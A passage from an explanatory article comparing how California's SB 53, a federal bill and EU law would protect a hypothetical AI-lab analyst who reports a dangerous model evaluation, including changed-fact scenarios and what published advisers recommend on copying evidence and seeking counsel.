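SB 53's test is the easiest for an employee to apply on her own, because she only has to read the file. The test's wording comes from California's general whistleblower statute. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employee "discloses" a violation under that statute even if the recipient already knows about it. If courts read SB 53 the same way, the analyst keeps her protection even if a colleague sent the Attorney General the same score a week earlier.

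The EU's test is harder to apply because she has to guess what the official already has. If the AI Office already had the score, the company could argue that her copy was unnecessary, though she should be protected because she could not have known.

"Regarding" is the loosest of the four and would let in nearly everything in the analyst's test folder, subject to the doubt about "lawful".

The letter's phrase, by contrast, depends on what the employee did beforehand and applies equally to every file. Once the process fails, a routine spreadsheet and an incriminating memo both become publishable. The only limit on content is the request to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

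### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows which cells move when one fact in the case changes and everything else stays the same.

| Changed fact | Letter | SB 53 and California's general statute | Federal bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer outside the safety team makes the report | None | Test method and source code to an authority become not protected if they are trade secrets | None | None |
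| The release breaks no law | None | Protected cells become arguable* | Test method and source code to an authority become arguable* | Every protected or arguable cell becomes not protected |
| She copied the files in bulk | None for the report, but the copying is not covered* | Every file, though not the concern, becomes arguable* | Every file, though not the concern, becomes arguable* | None for the files she reports |
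| She works in the EU | None | No longer applies | Probably no longer applies* | The EU rows now apply to her directly |

**An engineer outside the safety team.** Suppose a software engineer who works on making the product run faster finds the memo in a shared folder. Only the California cells change, because the other three texts don't depend on job title. He would probably have to rely on California's general statute. He could report the breach of the framework and probably attach the score and the memo, but the statute's trade secret exception means he wouldn't be protected if he disclosed the test method or the source code.

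He may also have trouble reporting inside the company. SB 53 guarantees the anonymous channel only to covered employees, and the Institute for Law & AI says it is not yet clear whether others will get access. If a company excludes them, fewer people could have written a given report, so its author is easier to identify.

Suppose the danger breaks no law, because the framework promises only that the company will consider the test before a release, and the company did. The results under the letter stay the same, because its principles cover risk whether or not a law is broken. Under SB 53, the analyst now needs reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger. A score of 31 doesn't measure how many people the model could hurt, so it becomes arguable whether even the bare concern is protected.

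The federal bill still covers the danger, but she can no longer use the federal immunity to help show that sending trade secrets was lawful. In the EU, the framework's wording matters less because Article 55 applies whatever the company promised. The table assumes that the company also complied with Article 55, but the EU entries would be the same if it hadn't.

The engineer on the other team would then have no protection in California even for the bare concern. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats this as the most important gap in the state's general statute.

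Suppose the analyst copies all 4,000 files in the test folder to a personal drive and sends five of them to the Attorney General. The EU rule addresses this most precisely, because its immunity for acquiring files covers only information "which is reported or publicly disclosed". Her report of the five files would still be protected, but the company could take legal action against her for copying the other 3,995.

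Under the federal bill, the company could argue that collecting and sending the files was a single unlawful act, which would leave even the score unprotected. In California, it could say it dismissed her for the 4,000 files, not the report, and a court order reinstating her while the case continues might not last. Under FindLaw's text of section 1107.1, such an order does not stop a developer from dismissing someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". She would have to persuade the judge that copying files for a report is related to the report.

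Her position could be worse if the company noticed the copying before she had sent anything. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, and she would not yet have disclosed any. The general statute also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she "may disclose" a violation. She could use that statute, but it has the trade secret exception that SB 53 leaves out.

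**An employee in the EU.** Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI whistleblowers, say that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. They say it covers an analyst who works in Dublin on an American contract and one who works in San Francisco on an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship. The San Francisco case matters for American companies with European subsidiaries, though a California court might not accept that the analyst is protected.

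An analyst who moves to Dublin gains protection for going to the press and a defence if the company sues her. SB 53 probably no longer applies, because California's Labor Code covers only employment contracts under California law. Her protection for disclosing the test method becomes slightly weaker, from probable to arguable.

The guide gives two reasons for her to be cautious about the EU cells. A 2024 European Commission report found that several member states still had to improve their laws on the scope of protection and on retaliation. According to the guide, it is also unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. If only the developer's own staff used its model, the EU cells would be much less certain. SB 53 does cover such risks, since it requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use.

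### What advisers tell employees to include

Published guidance covers where to send material and how to handle it more than how much to send. It agrees with the table on the choice of recipient. *Whistleblower Protections*, from Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53, recommends submitting confidentially to government agencies or going through an attorney, and warns that the law may restrict the public release of some content.

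Koivula and Koch come closest to advising on how much detail to include. They tell whistleblowers to write a dated timeline, stick to facts rather than opinions, and specify which rules the company broke. An analyst following this advice would send the score along with the concern, which the table supports for every authority. The advice also suits all three laws, because each protects only reports of certain kinds of breach or danger, and a report that names the rule and the date is easier to fit into one of those categories.

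Their advice on trade secrets is stricter than the Directive. They write that someone may disclose a trade secret only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. Article 21 does not include the public interest condition. The difference is small in practice because few reports of a dangerous AI model would fail a public interest test, but a cautious reader might hold back a file she could have sent.

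Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* would mislead readers in the other direction if they took it as a guide to the federal bill. The sheet says employees may share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies without violating their employment contracts, but may not disclose them publicly. It also describes protection for reporting that a company broke its public commitments, which would fit the analyst's case exactly. Neither provision is in the bill Senator Grassley introduced. The sheet's description of trade secrets fairly summarizes what many advocates want, and it is close to what the existing federal immunity already does for suspected violations of law.

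The advice conflicts most over copying. Koivula and Koch suggest that people who need to preserve evidence photograph it with a personal device that has Wi-Fi turned off, because an employer might detect a screenshot on a work computer. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* warns that taking printed files could be theft of intellectual property and that companies can record who prints what. It also quotes a handbook by Tom Devine and Tarek Maassarani, which tells whistleblowers to keep trade secrets and privileged material out of their personal email accounts.

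Some of this difference comes from the law in each place. In the EU, a photograph of the memo is covered if the analyst reports it. In California, a photograph of the test prompts is still a copy of a possible trade secret on a private phone. Following the advice about Wi-Fi makes the copying harder to detect but doesn't change whether it is lawful. Describing the file to the Attorney General remains safer there.

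Advisers agree that she should see a lawyer early. AIWI tells people in the United States to consult one before they contact the EU's AI Office, and says some of them may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike a general guide, a lawyer who sees the files can tell her which of them the law covers.

Outten & Golden, a law firm that advises whistleblowers, warns against using an AI chatbot instead. Conversations with a chatbot are not privileged, so the employee might have to hand them over in a lawsuit. Pasting in confidential material may also break her non-disclosure agreement or trade secret law. The risk is greater for staff at AI developers, because the chatbot may belong to the company they want to report.
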